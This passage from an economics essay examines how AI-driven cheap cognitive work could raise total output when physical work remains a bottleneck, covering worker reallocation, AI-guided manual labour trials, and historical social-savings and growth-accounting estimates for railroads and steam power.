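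When a product gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that its industry becomes a bigger part of the economy. Epoch AI's article contrasts British textiles, where this happened after power looms made cloth cheap, with American agriculture, which machines helped to shrink to 1 or 2 percent of GDP. Cognitive work could follow either path as it gets cheaper. The British example is less encouraging for the world as a whole, though, because Britain could sell its extra cloth abroad and the world has no outside buyers.

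The elasticity σ may also fall as AI spreads. Firms will probably start with the easiest substitutions, such as replacing a routine clinic visit with a video call, which leaves harder ones such as surgery and bedside care. An elasticity measured from small changes may therefore be much too high for a thousandfold increase in cognitive work. Thompson and colleagues add that as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on services such as healthcare and education, which still need many people on site.

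A single constant elasticity σ is therefore a simplification. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the related question of how easily AI replaces labour, and derives the elasticity from the costs of automation instead of assuming it is constant. Training or adapting an AI model for a task is a fixed cost, so AI's advantage over people depends on the scale of the task. Nobody seems to have derived the elasticity between physical and cognitive work in this way.

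For now, a σ of 0.3 to 0.6 is a reasonable guess for the first several years, when firms still have most of their existing buildings, equipment and products. With s = 1/3, this puts the ceiling at 19 to 84 percent above current output. Over several decades, σ could be much closer to 1, and the ceiling could then be many times current output. Both ceilings apply only while physical output stays the same.

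## What people can do while robots are missing

Even without robots, physical output can rise if more people do physical work or if AI helps them do it better. Either change would raise the ceiling on total output. When cognitive work is unlimited, 20 percent more physical output means 20 percent more total output. At σ = 0.3, unlimited cognitive work alone would add about the same amount.

### Moving office workers into physical jobs

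An example shows how much moving workers into physical jobs could add to output. As before, cognitive labour, physical labour and capital each receive a third of income, and σ is 0.3. If AI does all the cognitive work and the people it replaces stop working, output can rise to 1.19 times its original level. If they all take physical jobs instead, physical labour doubles, and the effect on output depends on what equipment they have.

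| Illustration: every released worker moves | Maximum output, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| Extra workers are useless without extra equipment | 1.19 |
| Same equipment, labour and capital hard to interchange (elasticity 0.3) | 1.5 |
| Same equipment, labour and capital easier to interchange (elasticity 1) | 1.7 |
| Twice the equipment | 2.4 |

The figure of 1.7 comes from assuming that labour and capital have equal shares in the remaining tasks and that the elasticity is 1. Doubling labour alone then multiplies the output of those tasks by √2, or 1.41, and 1.19 × 1.41 is about 1.7. The lower figure of 1.5 is based on the elasticity that Gechert and colleagues reached after correcting the published estimates.

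Workplaces differ in how many extra people they can use. A restaurant that opens only for dinner could serve lunch with a second team in the same kitchen. A steelworks that already runs day and night has no idle furnace for extra workers to run, and only one person can operate an excavator at a time. Binder expects idle and underused factories to increase production at the start of a robot boom, because investors would bid up the price of physical goods. Factory employment might then rise for a while.

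The doubling is also too optimistic because it weights workers by their pay. A lawyer who earned three times as much as a roofer won't do three times as much roofing. Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37 percent of American jobs from home, so moving everyone in those jobs to physical work would increase the number of physical workers by only 59 percent. With the same equipment and an elasticity of 1, output would then reach 1.5 times its original level instead of 1.7.

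### How many people would move by 2030

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published a model of this movement in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The model divides American workers into those in cognitive occupations, who make up 62 percent, and all others. The cognitive group covers management, professional, sales and office work, so it includes nurses and teachers. The model has three scenarios, and the economists do not assign probabilities to them.

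| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

In this model, GDP can rise by more than 19 percent because σ = 0.5 and the capital stock can grow. In the extreme scenario, capital ends up 56 percent larger than it would be without AI, though the model doesn't distinguish computers from excavators.

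In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, but physical labour does not come close to doubling. The employment and unemployment figures imply that by 2030 fewer than two in five of the people who leave cognitive jobs have found work in other occupations, and the rest are unemployed. The number of workers in other occupations grows by about 13 percent. In the illustration above, that would raise output by only about 6 percent if equipment stayed the same and the elasticity were 1.

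The slow movement partly reflects how people changed jobs before AI. Between 2010 and 2019, 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job took one outside the cognitive occupations. The share was 28 percent for sales and office workers but only 10 percent for managers and professionals. These figures may be a poor guide to the future, because most unemployed managers in those years could still hope to find another management job. If AI took most of those jobs, more managers would have a reason to retrain. In their two faster scenarios, Korinek and colleagues instead assume that switching gets harder, because many people would be searching at once for jobs that employers haven't yet created.

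People might also stay in office work for less money. When the economists let pay in cognitive jobs adjust freely in the extreme scenario, it ends up 42 percent lower than without AI, but cognitive employment falls by only 1.3 percent. In every version of the model, people who do switch immediately earn the going wage in their new occupation, so it leaves out the months or years a former accountant might need to work as fast as other electricians. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why its projections stop at 2030.

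### If people must still do one task in twenty

Binder argues that a few tasks that machines can't do would do little to prevent very fast growth, because displaced workers could move into them. Suppose people must still do one task in twenty, and 5 of every 100 workers already do it. The 95 whom machines replace can join them, so production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. Binder expects that engineers will probably have automated the last tasks by then.

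The arithmetic holds even if the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. In the earlier example, which had the same 5 percent share, output rose only 3.6-fold because nobody moved into the remaining tasks. But in Binder's example, robots already do most physical work. If people still had to do half of all work, as they might without robots, output could only double by the same reasoning. In Binder's heavy industries, output could triple if people did the third of tasks that need hands, and rise about seventeenfold if they did only the manual maintenance.

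Training could limit growth long before workers run short. To put everyone to work, the 5 experienced workers would have to train 95 others, or 19 each. If every trained worker could train one newcomer a year, the skilled workforce would double annually and reach twenty times its original size in a little over four years. That would be just fast enough to keep up with an economy whose output doubled every year. If training a newcomer took two years, a shortage of skilled workers would begin in the first year, while most of the released workers were still waiting to be trained.

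The jobs may also be far from the people who could do them. Someone has to be at a smelter to repair it, and the nearest unemployed accountants may live in another country. Companies could build some new factories near available workers, but they have less choice about where to put a mine.

The remaining tasks may also require very different skills. Someone who quickly learns to rewire a building may be bad at teaching kindergarten. If the economy needs all the remaining tasks in fixed proportions, the job that is hardest to staff limits how much it can produce.

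Equipment is a smaller problem in Binder's economy than in one without robots, because automated factories can make the tools and trucks that people need. The argument shows that human labour could support a large expansion, but not that it would arrive in time. An introductory note to Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, similarly criticises Binder's wider analysis for showing that an industrial explosion is possible but revealing little about how likely one is.

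### AI that tells workers what to do

AI could also make each physical worker more productive. Davidson and Hadshar call this AI-directed human labour, and expect it to come before fully automated factories because it needs only better AI. Workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. The AI would follow their work and advise them moment by moment, for example on which bolt to loosen next. It could also use the recordings to reorganise a whole factory, or to adjust the plans of many crews when one fell behind.

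Davidson and Hadshar estimated in May 2025 that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiplied factors of 2 for higher worker productivity, 3 for better-run organisations and 2 for a larger manual workforce to get 12, which they rounded to 10.

The factor for better workers comes mainly from studies of how much output varies between people in the same firm. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. Davidson and Hadshar extend this to three standard deviations, which gives 1.6 times the average, or 1.9 times using another study. Only about one worker in 740 would be that good if performance were normally distributed. Part of that worker's advantage is probably strength, dexterity or stamina, which advice can't supply. But AI might find methods that even the best workers don't know.

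The factor of 3 for organisations comes from differences in productivity between firms. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that moving a firm up by two standard deviations would make it 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. They chose two standard deviations instead of three because AI without robots would do less to improve things like equipment. But a firm can be two standard deviations above average because of newer machines, a better location or a more profitable product, none of which other firms could get from advice. Some firms also do better because they employ better workers, so multiplying this factor by the previous one counts part of the gain twice.

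Davidson and Hadshar give no source for the doubling they attribute to extra workers. These are the same released office workers as in the illustration, where doubling physical labour without adding equipment raised physical output by at most 41 percent.

A more cautious calculation would use factors of 1.2 for workers, 1.7 for organisations and 1.4 for extra labour, which together multiply physical output by about 2.9. That would still be a very large gain, but it also requires every released worker to move. The gain could be larger in poorer countries, where many firms are further behind the best, although advice won't fix an unreliable power supply.

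### What trials of AI guidance have found

Few studies have tested AI guidance on physical work in real workplaces. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) notes that research on AI assistance for professionals typically involves desk work.

The largest randomised trial found a small gain. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work* studied nearly 6,000 people who collect groceries for Instacart, a delivery company, in about 160 American shops. Those who received real-time directions to each product picked items 3.29 percent faster than the others, and their refund rate was 3.83 percent lower. The tool helped less skilled shoppers catch up, but they needed experience to benefit fully. Less experienced shoppers relied on it more but didn't consistently do better, according to INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026). The system only helped people find products,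 so an AI that watches the whole job might produce a larger gain.

Reported gains in repair are much larger, but the evidence is weaker. 24x7's *AI Enabling 39% Faster Repairs, Field Service Report Shows* describes a 2025 report by Aquant, a company that sells AI tools for technicians. The report covers nearly 160 service organisations and says such tools cut repair time by 39 percent. At that speed, a technician could do 64 percent more repairs in the same time. This wasn't a randomised trial, and organisations that buy the tools may be better run in other ways.

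UCLA Anderson Review reports a larger gain from a warehouse field experiment, in which productivity rose by an average of 17.9 percent when workers believed that an algorithm had set their workload. The gain came from that belief, so it isn't evidence that AI gives better instructions.

In construction, researchers have mostly tested headsets that show workers a building plan in front of them. In *Exploring the impact of augmented reality on work performance*, a detailed digital model improved every measure for novices, and every measure except the error rate for professionals. Paper plans did worst, but some participants found the headset distracting. ASCE's *Do augmented reality headsets help construction workers or add more work* (2026) notes that many earlier studies used scaled-down tasks, low-risk tools or unrealistic site conditions, and describes a more realistic experiment in which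 participants assembled a full-size timber wall with a nail gun. Smart glasses and AI planning were still at an early stage on European building sites in July 2026, according to DW's *How AI makes construction more efficient*.

Short experiments with beginners give the most impressive results. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), people attempted unfamiliar physical tasks such as applying a tourniquet. On the first attempt, the success rate was 70 percent with AI guidance, 29 percent with paper instructions and 20 percent with no help. People who had used the AI once then succeeded 67 percent of the time without it, so they had learned from it.

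AI assistance helped less with longer and harder work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 novices through eight weeks of hands-on laboratory work. Those with access to AI chatbots tended to get further, but they weren't significantly more likely to finish than those with only the ordinary internet. AI has improved a great deal since mid-2025. The participants also had to stop and ask for help, whereas Davidson and Hadshar imagine an AI that watches continuously and speaks up before a mistake.

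These results make sense if guidance helps most when people don't know what to do next. A beginner applying a tourniquet needs that help, but an experienced grocery picker already knows the shop and spends much of their time walking and reaching. For now, a gain of tens of percent in jobs that involve a lot of diagnosis, such as repair, therefore seems more plausible than a doubling across all manual work.

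Guidance could matter more for retraining. If it let each experienced technician train four newcomers a year instead of one, a workforce could grow twentyfold in under two years instead of more than four. The experiment with unfamiliar tasks suggests that AI can speed up learning, but the laboratory and Instacart trials give reason to doubt that it can quickly replace experience.

### Whether workers would accept it

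Workers also have to follow the advice. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (November 2026) describes a laboratory test in which a camera tracked eight people assembling a product. They sometimes ignored the system's prompts. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work* notes that gig companies can't easily make people use such tools.

Some workers already choose to use AI. The vendor Bourne AI surveyed 1,000 skilled tradespeople in the United States and Europe in May and June 2026. Of those in building services, such as plumbers and electricians, 42 percent used consumer AI on the job, according to Plumbing & Mechanical's *New survey reveals the job tradespeople most want AI to solve*. But AI-directed labour would require a camera and microphone to run for most of the working day, whereas a plumber who uses a phone to ask AI about a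 boiler fault can put the phone away afterward.

An employer could use the same recordings to set a faster pace, discipline people or train the robots that will replace them. UCLA Anderson Review describes tracked workplaces as an assault on privacy, and Davidson and Hadshar accept that raising productivity might take away some of people's freedom. Unions and regulators could restrict the recording, or workers could switch it off.

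Experienced workers may be in a strong position to refuse to wear a camera. If manual wages rise by a third, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, an electrician who dislikes wearing one can probably find an employer who doesn't require it. A former office worker who can't yet wire a house without the AI's help has less choice.

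## How social savings measure a technology's importance

People guided by AI could do some of the work that robots would otherwise do, and the better they do it, the less an economy loses by having no robots. In the 1960s, economic historians developed a method for measuring this kind of loss to work out how much poorer the United States would have been without railroads. They have argued about the answer ever since.

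### The formula

The social saving of a technology is the extra cost of doing by the next best means everything that people now do with it:

social saving = (old unit cost − new unit cost) × quantity after the innovation

If a million people pay $8 for something that would otherwise cost $10, the social saving is $2 million, as Leunig explains in *Social savings* (2010). Historians usually express the saving as a share of national income. Since records of costs are rare, they use prices instead, which is accurate only if competition keeps prices close to costs.

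The formula overstates the gain when a lower price leads people to buy more. Suppose a machine cuts the price of paving from $20 to $10 a square metre, and a town then buys 100 square metres a year instead of 50. The formula gives a social saving of $10 × 100, or $1,000. But the town wasn't willing to pay $20 for the extra 50 square metres. Each was worth between $10 and $20 to it, so the gain on each was less than $10.

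The rise in consumer surplus is a better measure. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they pay. Calculating its rise requires the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. In the paving example the elasticity is 1, since halving the price doubles the amount people buy, and consumer surplus rises by about $690. The gap between the two measures widens as the price falls further. Leunig calculates that, at an elasticity of 1, the rise in consumer surplus is 95 percent of the social saving when the price falls by 10 percent, but only 26 percent when the price falls by 90 percent.

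*Social Savings as a Measure of the Contribution of a New Technology* (Crafts, 2004) shows that the social saving, as a share of GDP, also equals the percentage rise in an industry's total factor productivity multiplied by the industry's revenue as a share of GDP. The paving machine doubles output per unit of input, a rise of 100 percent, and the town spends $1,000 a year on paving, so the saving is again $1,000. The social saving excludes the ordinary profit on the machine, because its owners could have earned a similar profit on another investment. Growth accounting includes that profit, so it gives a higher figure.

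### American railroads in 1890

Before 1960, few historians doubted that railroads had been essential to American growth. Boats carried about six times as much freight as railroads in 1851–52, but by 1889 railroads carried about five times as much as boats. Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, argued that this shift shows that railroads were cheaper, but not by how much. If boats and railroads are nearly interchangeable for moving wheat, shippers will switch to save a few cents, so railroads could carry almost everything and still save the country very little.

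Robert Fogel tested this with the farm trade of 1890. Midwestern cities such as Chicago collected grain and meat from the surrounding farms and sent them to about 90 cities in the East and South. Fogel's 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, compared the cost of shipping wheat, corn, beef and pork by rail and by water on a sample of 30 of the 825 possible routes. Water rates were often low, but boats were slow, sometimes lost their cargo, and couldn't run when the canals froze. Fogel added an estimate of these costs to the water rates.

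The result depended almost entirely on which alternative the railroads were compared with. Leunig reports that railroads would have saved more than a third of national income if horse-drawn wagons had been the only other way to move goods. With canals and rivers available, the 1962 article put the saving on long-distance farm trade at about 1 percent of national income, and the book lowered it to 0.6 percent. In a review of the book, economic historian Lance Davis notes that the saving would have been only 1.3 percent even if the railroads had carried these goods for free.

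Railroads mattered more for the short trip from the farm to the nearest big market, because many farms were far from water. Fogel first calculated what it would have cost to move the same crops by wagon and boat. This method gave absurd results for farms that existed only because a railroad ran nearby, since carting their crops to a distant canal would have cost more than the crops were worth. He then assumed that farmers would have abandoned such land, and counted its lost value instead. The first method gave a saving of 2.8 percent of gross national product (GNP) and the second 2.1 percent.

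Without railroads, though, people would probably have built more canals. Fogel proposed 37, totaling 5,000 miles, and used detailed terrain maps to check that the routes and gradients were practical. These canals and better roads would have cut the saving on short trips to between 1.0 and 1.2 percent. Fogel then extrapolated rather crudely from the farm results to other freight, and concluded that railroads saved at most 4.7 percent of GNP on all freight. This figure excludes passengers.

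According to Davis, the book's main conclusion is that without railroads, Americans would have reached their January 1890 income per person about three months later, at the end of March. That delay fits the saving on long-distance farm trade much better than the upper figure for all freight, 4.7 percent. If income per person grows by 2 percent a year, making up a loss that large takes more than two years.

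Albert Fishlow, who studied American railroads as they were in 1859, found that the lines that replaced wagons were worth far more than the trunk lines between big cities, even though they carried less traffic. By Leunig's account, the trunk lines provided only 8 percent of the total saving. They mostly ran where there were already good canals.

The same could be true of robots. They may be easiest to install in factories that already have good machinery, but there they replace a fairly cheap way of doing the work. A robot that could repair pipes inside old buildings might save much more per hour, because people now do that work slowly by hand.

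Estimates for other countries mostly fit this pattern. Crafts lists freight savings of 4.1 percent of national income for England and Wales in 1865, but 31.5 percent in 1910 for Mexico, which had few waterways. The saving also depends on how much people use the technology. In England and Wales it rose to 10.2 percent by 1890, as railways improved and carried more. China's railways saved only 0.5 percent in 1933, which Leunig suggests may be partly because the country had built too few of them. A small saving in the early years of robots would therefore be a poor guide to their eventual importance.

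Historians can also misjudge the alternative. Crafts reports that the estimate for Spain in 1912 fell from 18.5 to 7.0 percent when later research found that road transport had cost less than previously thought. The British passenger estimates are even more sensitive to the assumed alternative. Gary Hawke calculated that railways saved passengers 5.8 percent of GDP in 1865 if first-class travellers would otherwise have hired a private carriage at 24 pence a mile. If they would have taken an inside seat on a stagecoach at 4 pence, the saving was only 1.6 percent, according to Leunig's *Time is Money* (2005). Leunig cut Hawke's higher figure by two thirds, partly because third-class passengers would probably have walked.

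### Objections to the railroad estimates

The formula holds the amount of freight fixed, whatever it costs to move. Boyd and Walton objected to this in 1972 and showed that it was a poor assumption for passengers. Fogel agreed in *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979) and called on historians to estimate the elasticities of demand. An elasticity of 1 would reduce Fogel's farm saving by 28 percent and Fishlow's freight saving by 48 percent.

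Fogel's original purpose was to test whether railroads were indispensable, and an overestimate was good enough for that. If even an exaggerated saving is less than 5 percent, the true one must be smaller. But this reasoning only works if the calculation doesn't also leave out large gains, and most of the other objections are that it might.

McClelland, in *Railroads, American Growth, and the New Economic History*, questioned the use of 1890 prices. Leunig explains that a lower price isn't a saving for society if it only moves money from carriers to their customers. He adds that without railroads, boats would have had to carry far more freight than they did in 1890. Congestion might have made water transport more expensive, or larger vessels might have made it cheaper. Fogel replied that anyone could run a boat on the canals, so competition kept prices close to costs. He also presented evidence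 that water transport tended to get cheaper as it expanded.

Holmes and Schmitz (2001), in *Competition at Work*, argue that this reply covers only the canals. Cotton from the Mississippi had to change vessels in New Orleans, where the dockworkers' unions could charge high prices because there was no other good route. In the mid-1880s, the extra pay they could demand was 20 to 30 percent of the cost of shipping cotton from there to New York. Once railroads offered other routes, the wages of the men who packed cotton into ships fell by as much as a fifth between 1885 and 1905, while wages in the area generally rose. Their union also let them work faster.

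Railroads had already lowered water prices by 1890, so those prices understate what shippers would have paid without railroads. The usual calculation also misses the savings to people who shipped by water. Holmes and Schmitz think Fogel's estimate may be far too small, but they don't calculate a new one. Their best evidence is for cotton in New Orleans, where the unions were unusually strong, so it would be a mistake to apply the same markup to all American freight. Some of the higher price there was also a transfer to dockworkers.

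Paul David objected in 1969 that cheap transport also helps other industries grow, and that some of them have lower costs at a larger scale. Leunig gives the example of the retailer Sears, which could buy and store goods cheaply because it sold so many of them. It needed fast, reliable deliveries to sell at that volume. David suggested that such gains could be ten times the social saving, but named no industries in which they occurred. Crafts cites simulations in which they increase the benefits of better transport by as much as 50 percent, which would raise Fogel's 4.7 percent only to about 7.

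Fishlow made no such correction and reached a higher figure. In 2000 he still maintained that railroads' freight savings in 1890 were at least 10 percent of GDP. Leunig warns against treating any single estimate as authoritative, because two such careful historians disagreed.

### Estimates based on access to markets

More recent studies compare American counties instead of pricing each shipment. A county's market access measures how cheaply it can trade with all the others, and a new railroad line can change it even from hundreds of miles away. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) calculated each county's market access and estimated how much it raised the value of farmland. From this they calculated that losing the railroads would have cost 3.2 percent of GNP in 1890, which is close to Fogel's answer despite the very different method.

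Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, used a similar approach for manufacturing and found much larger effects. In the average county, manufacturers spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. They take this as evidence that firms were producing too little, perhaps because they lacked competition or couldn't borrow enough to expand. If so, an extra dollar of inputs produced more than a dollar's worth of goods. When railroads led manufacturers to expand, the country gained the difference between the value of the extra goods and the cost of the extra inputs.

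The size of this gain depends on what would have happened to the population. If it had stayed the same, productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 percent lower without railroads. Hornbeck and Rotemberg add Fogel's direct saving of 2.7 percent, for a total of about 8 percent. If people had instead stayed away until real wages were as high as they were with railroads, productivity would have been 27 percent lower and the population 66 percent lower. Productivity here means the total value of output minus the total cost of inputs, so it falls when fewer people are producing things.

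Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the truth lies between these extremes. If the population had been a third smaller, roughly the share made up of immigrants and their children, the loss would have been 14 percent. They also find that Fogel's 5,000 miles of canals would have prevented only 12 percent of the loss in the 27 percent case.

These results assume that the gap between revenue and costs shows that firms produced too little. With no gap, the indirect gain would be zero. If the gap existed only in manufacturing and not in farming, the 27 percent would fall to 16.5 percent. Still, the social saving can't be a reliable upper limit if expanding other industries brings its own gains. Hornbeck and Rotemberg find similar gaps in modern American data, so a technology that makes physical work cheaper today could also have large indirect effects.

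### The same calculation for robots

The method can be applied to robots using invented prices. Suppose physical labour receives a third of GDP and costs $30 an hour. Robots then take over half of this work, charging $10 for what a person does in an hour, and the total amount of physical work stays the same. That half used to cost 16.7 percent of GDP, and its cost falls by two thirds, so the social saving is 11 percent of GDP.

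The saving is much smaller if AI guidance has already made human labor cheaper. If workers get twice as much done in an hour for the same pay, a job that takes an hour today would cost $15 with human workers, and using robots instead would save only $5.

| Illustration: the best alternative to robots | Cost of what a person does in an hour today | Social saving of robots, as a share of today's GDP |
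|---|---|---|
| People whose wages have risen by a third | $40 | 16.7% |
| People at today's wages | $30 | 11.1% |
| People whom AI guidance makes 20 percent more productive | $25 | 8.3% |
| People whom AI guidance makes twice as productive | $15 | 2.8% |

Doubling productivity across all manual work would take much better guidance than any yet tested, so 8.3 percent is more cautious than 2.8. The first row is also plausible, since manual wages rise by about a third in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Better AI could therefore lower the value of robots by making manual workers more productive, or increase it by making those workers more expensive.

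The value of robots also depends on whether they come before or after the guidance. If guidance came first and halved the cost of all physical work, it would save 16.7 percent of GDP, and robots would then save another 2.8 percent. If robots came first, they would save 11.1 percent, and guidance would then save another 8.3 percent on the work that people still did. The total is 19.4 percent either way, but robots seem four times as valuable when they come first.

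Holmes and Schmitz's objection applies here too. Once robots do half the physical work, the people they replace will compete for the other half, which could push the wage down to, say, $20. The correct comparison is still with $30 labour, because the wage would not have fallen without the robots. Comparing them with $20 labour would understate the saving, at only 5.6 percent.

The 11 percent also requires the replaced workers to find jobs as productive as their old ones. Crafts describes the social saving as resources that a new technology releases for use elsewhere in the economy. If the workers stayed unemployed, total output wouldn't rise, because the economy would get the same amount of physical work as before and some of its resources would now go into making robots.

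A technology matters only to the extent that its best substitute is worse. According to Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?* (2013), Fogel's former co-teacher at the University of Chicago has students ask what any new technology is substituting for. For robots, the answer will vary by task. A technician with good AI advice might be nearly as cheap as a repair robot, but advice can do little to speed up someone who carries boxes all day. An average saving could hide a few tasks for which the human alternative remains very expensive, just as Fogel's average included farms that depended on wagons.

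### Why the method works better for small changes

So far the illustration has kept the amount of physical work fixed, but people would probably buy more of it if it became much cheaper. The next table assumes a price elasticity of 1 for the work that robots take over, so if its cost falls to a third, for example, people buy three times as much. The percentages are again shares of today's GDP.

| Illustration: cost of robot work | Amount of this work, compared with today | Saving on today's amount | Rise in consumer surplus | Social saving |
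|---|---|---|---|---|
| $27 | 1.1 times | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| $10 | 3 times | 11% | 18% | 33% |
| $3 | 10 times | 15% | 38% | 150% |

When robots are only slightly cheaper than people, all three measures nearly agree. When robots cost a tenth as much, the social saving is ten times the saving on today's amount of work and four times the rise in consumer surplus. The social saving exceeds today's GDP because it counts work that people would buy only at $3 as if they would have paid $30 for it. Even the consumer surplus figure is uncertain, since nobody knows whether the elasticity would stay at 1 over such a wide range of prices.

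Ford's Model T is a real example of this problem. Leunig calculates that Ford's production line saved American buyers $786 per car in 1916 compared with 1909, in 1916 dollars. With 577,036 cars sold, the social saving was $453 million, or about 1 percent of GDP. But the price had fallen by more than two thirds, to $360, and many of the buyers wouldn't have bought a Model T at the old price. At an elasticity of 1, the rise in consumer surplus would be only about half the social saving, which is still a large gain from reorganising how people and machines did physical work in one company.

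A transformative technology also lets people do things that weren't possible before, so there may be no old cost to compare it with. Leunig finds that British railways at first mainly made travel cheaper for affluent people, but later gave ordinary people their first fast way to travel. By 1912 the time passengers saved was worth three times what they saved on fares, and the total saving exceeded 13 percent of GDP. To calculate this, Leunig had to put a price on an hour of a Victorian labourer's time. Valuing the work of robots in places where no person could survive would be harder still.

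The most serious difficulty in applying social savings to robots is that the supply of human workers is limited. McClelland asked what it would have cost for canals to carry all the railroads' freight, and Americans could have dug more canals to carry it. But if robots did ten times as much physical work as people do now, people couldn't do the same amount at $30 an hour or any other wage. Even if everyone who now does cognitive work switched to physical work, physical labour would only double, and guidance would have to make each worker five times as productive to match the robots.

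Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate of the loss without railroads rises from 5.5 to 27 percent when they allow the population to change. Robots would add to the workforce much as immigrants did, but factories could produce them far faster than the American population ever grew.

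## How much of a technology's effect came from later inventions

A social saving measures a technology's value in a single year, so it can't show whether that value came from the original invention or from improvements made decades later. Growth accounting is more useful here because it measures a technology's contribution to growth in each period. It shows that James Watt's steam engine added very little to British growth until engineers combined it with other inventions.

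### The two parts of a technology's contribution

A new technology raises output per worker in two ways. Workers get more of the new equipment, which economists call capital deepening, and the industry that makes or runs the equipment becomes more productive. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, adds the two together:

contribution to growth = (income share of the technology's capital × growth of that capital per worker) + (its sector's share of output × TFP growth in that sector)

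British railways added 0.26 percentage points to annual growth between 1850 and 1870. Capital deepening contributed 0.12 points, which is railway profits as a share of GDP (an average of 2.1 percent) multiplied by the annual growth of railway capital per worker (5.9 percent). Growth in the railways' total factor productivity contributed the other 0.14 points, which is their receipts as a share of GDP (4.0 percent) multiplied by their annual productivity growth (3.5 percent).

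A social saving leaves out capital deepening, because Fogel's method excludes the ordinary return on the equipment. The gap between the social saving and the full contribution was especially wide between 1830 and 1850, when companies were laying the main lines. Railways contributed 0.16 points a year in that period, but 0.14 of this was capital deepening, leaving 0.02 by Fogel's standard.

Exports can also make the two measures differ. Growth accounting records what a country produces, even if most of the benefit goes to foreign customers. British cotton mills exported about half their output during the industrial revolution, while the price of cotton goods fell steeply relative to other prices. Crafts cites Knick Harley's calculation that the industry's growth made Britain better off by a little over 11 percent of its 1841 income. Ignoring the fall in export prices would have raised the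 figure to 25 percent. A country that exports most of the robots it makes could also see much of the benefit go to foreign customers.

The standard formula can also underestimate TFP growth if capital and labour are hard to substitute for each other and inventions mainly save labour. Crafts (2010), in *The Contribution of New Technology to Economic Growth*, calculates that allowing for this, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, raises estimated American TFP growth between 1835 and 1890 from 0.24 to 0.9 percent a year. Differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point between technologies therefore mean little.

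### Steam in Britain

Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. By 1800, steam supplied 35,000 horsepower in Britain and water supplied 120,000. Crafts estimates the social saving from cheaper steam power at 0.2 percent of GDP by then. The historian G. N. von Tunzelmann, whose 1978 book supplied many of the cost figures, had also found modest savings. Steam did not catch up with water power until 1830, when steam engines still made up only about 1.5 percent of the country's capital.

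The table gives Crafts's estimates of how much each use of steam added to annual growth in output per worker, in percentage points.

| | 1760–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary engines | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Railways | none | none | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Steamships | none | none | negligible | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| All steam | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

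The annual contributions add up to about 26 percentage points over the 150 years, and only one of those points came before 1830. Railways and steamships account for 62 percent of the total, and stationary engines after 1850 for another 31 percent. Leaving out capital deepening, as Fogel would have done, makes all the numbers smaller, but the peak is still between 1850 and 1870.

Stationary steam engines became much more useful once they could run at high pressure, because high pressure saves coal. A Newcomen engine, the type in use before Watt, burned about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds, mid-nineteenth-century high-pressure engines needed 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century needed 2.

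Cornish engineers were building high-pressure steam engines in the early nineteenth century because coal was very expensive at the local tin mines. The Lancashire cotton mills had cheap coal and needed reliable power, so they had little reason to copy the Cornish engines. High pressure made economic sense in the mills only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s, and physicists didn't fully explain why it saved fuel until about 1850. The annual cost of a horsepower in a typical mill barely changed between 1800 and 1830, then fell from £20.40 in 1830 to £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

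Steam took even longer to become profitable on long sea voyages. A steamship crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but the ships of that time had to carry so much coal that they had little room for cargo. In 1870 a steam voyage of more than about 3,500 miles was still unprofitable. By the 1890s, more efficient engines and hulls of cheap, light steel had made it profitable to steam from Britain to California or the Far East.

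Railways had their effect much sooner. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the network's capital was worth 30 percent of GDP. The railways' contribution shrank after 1870, when most of the network was in place and their productivity was growing more slowly.

These figures don't show exactly how much of the growth the later inventions caused. Growth accounting divides growth by type of equipment, and some mills would have bought more engines after 1850 even if the design had never improved. Locomotives also drew partly on Watt's work. But even crediting Watt with every stationary engine up to 1910 would give him only 38 percent of steam's contribution.

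Steam also contributed less to British growth than many people assume. Output per worker grew by about 0.5 percent a year between 1801 and 1831, and steam provided about one twenty-fifth of that growth. Between 1873 and 1913, output per worker grew by 0.9 percent a year, and steam provided about a third.

### How the Corliss engine widened the use of steam

The Corliss steam engine shows how a single improvement can open up new uses for an older technology. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg point out in *A General Purpose Technology at Work* that American factories had cheap, abundant water power, but only where the land and climate were suitable. Steam could power factories away from rivers, but in most places it didn't become cheaper than water until the 1850s.

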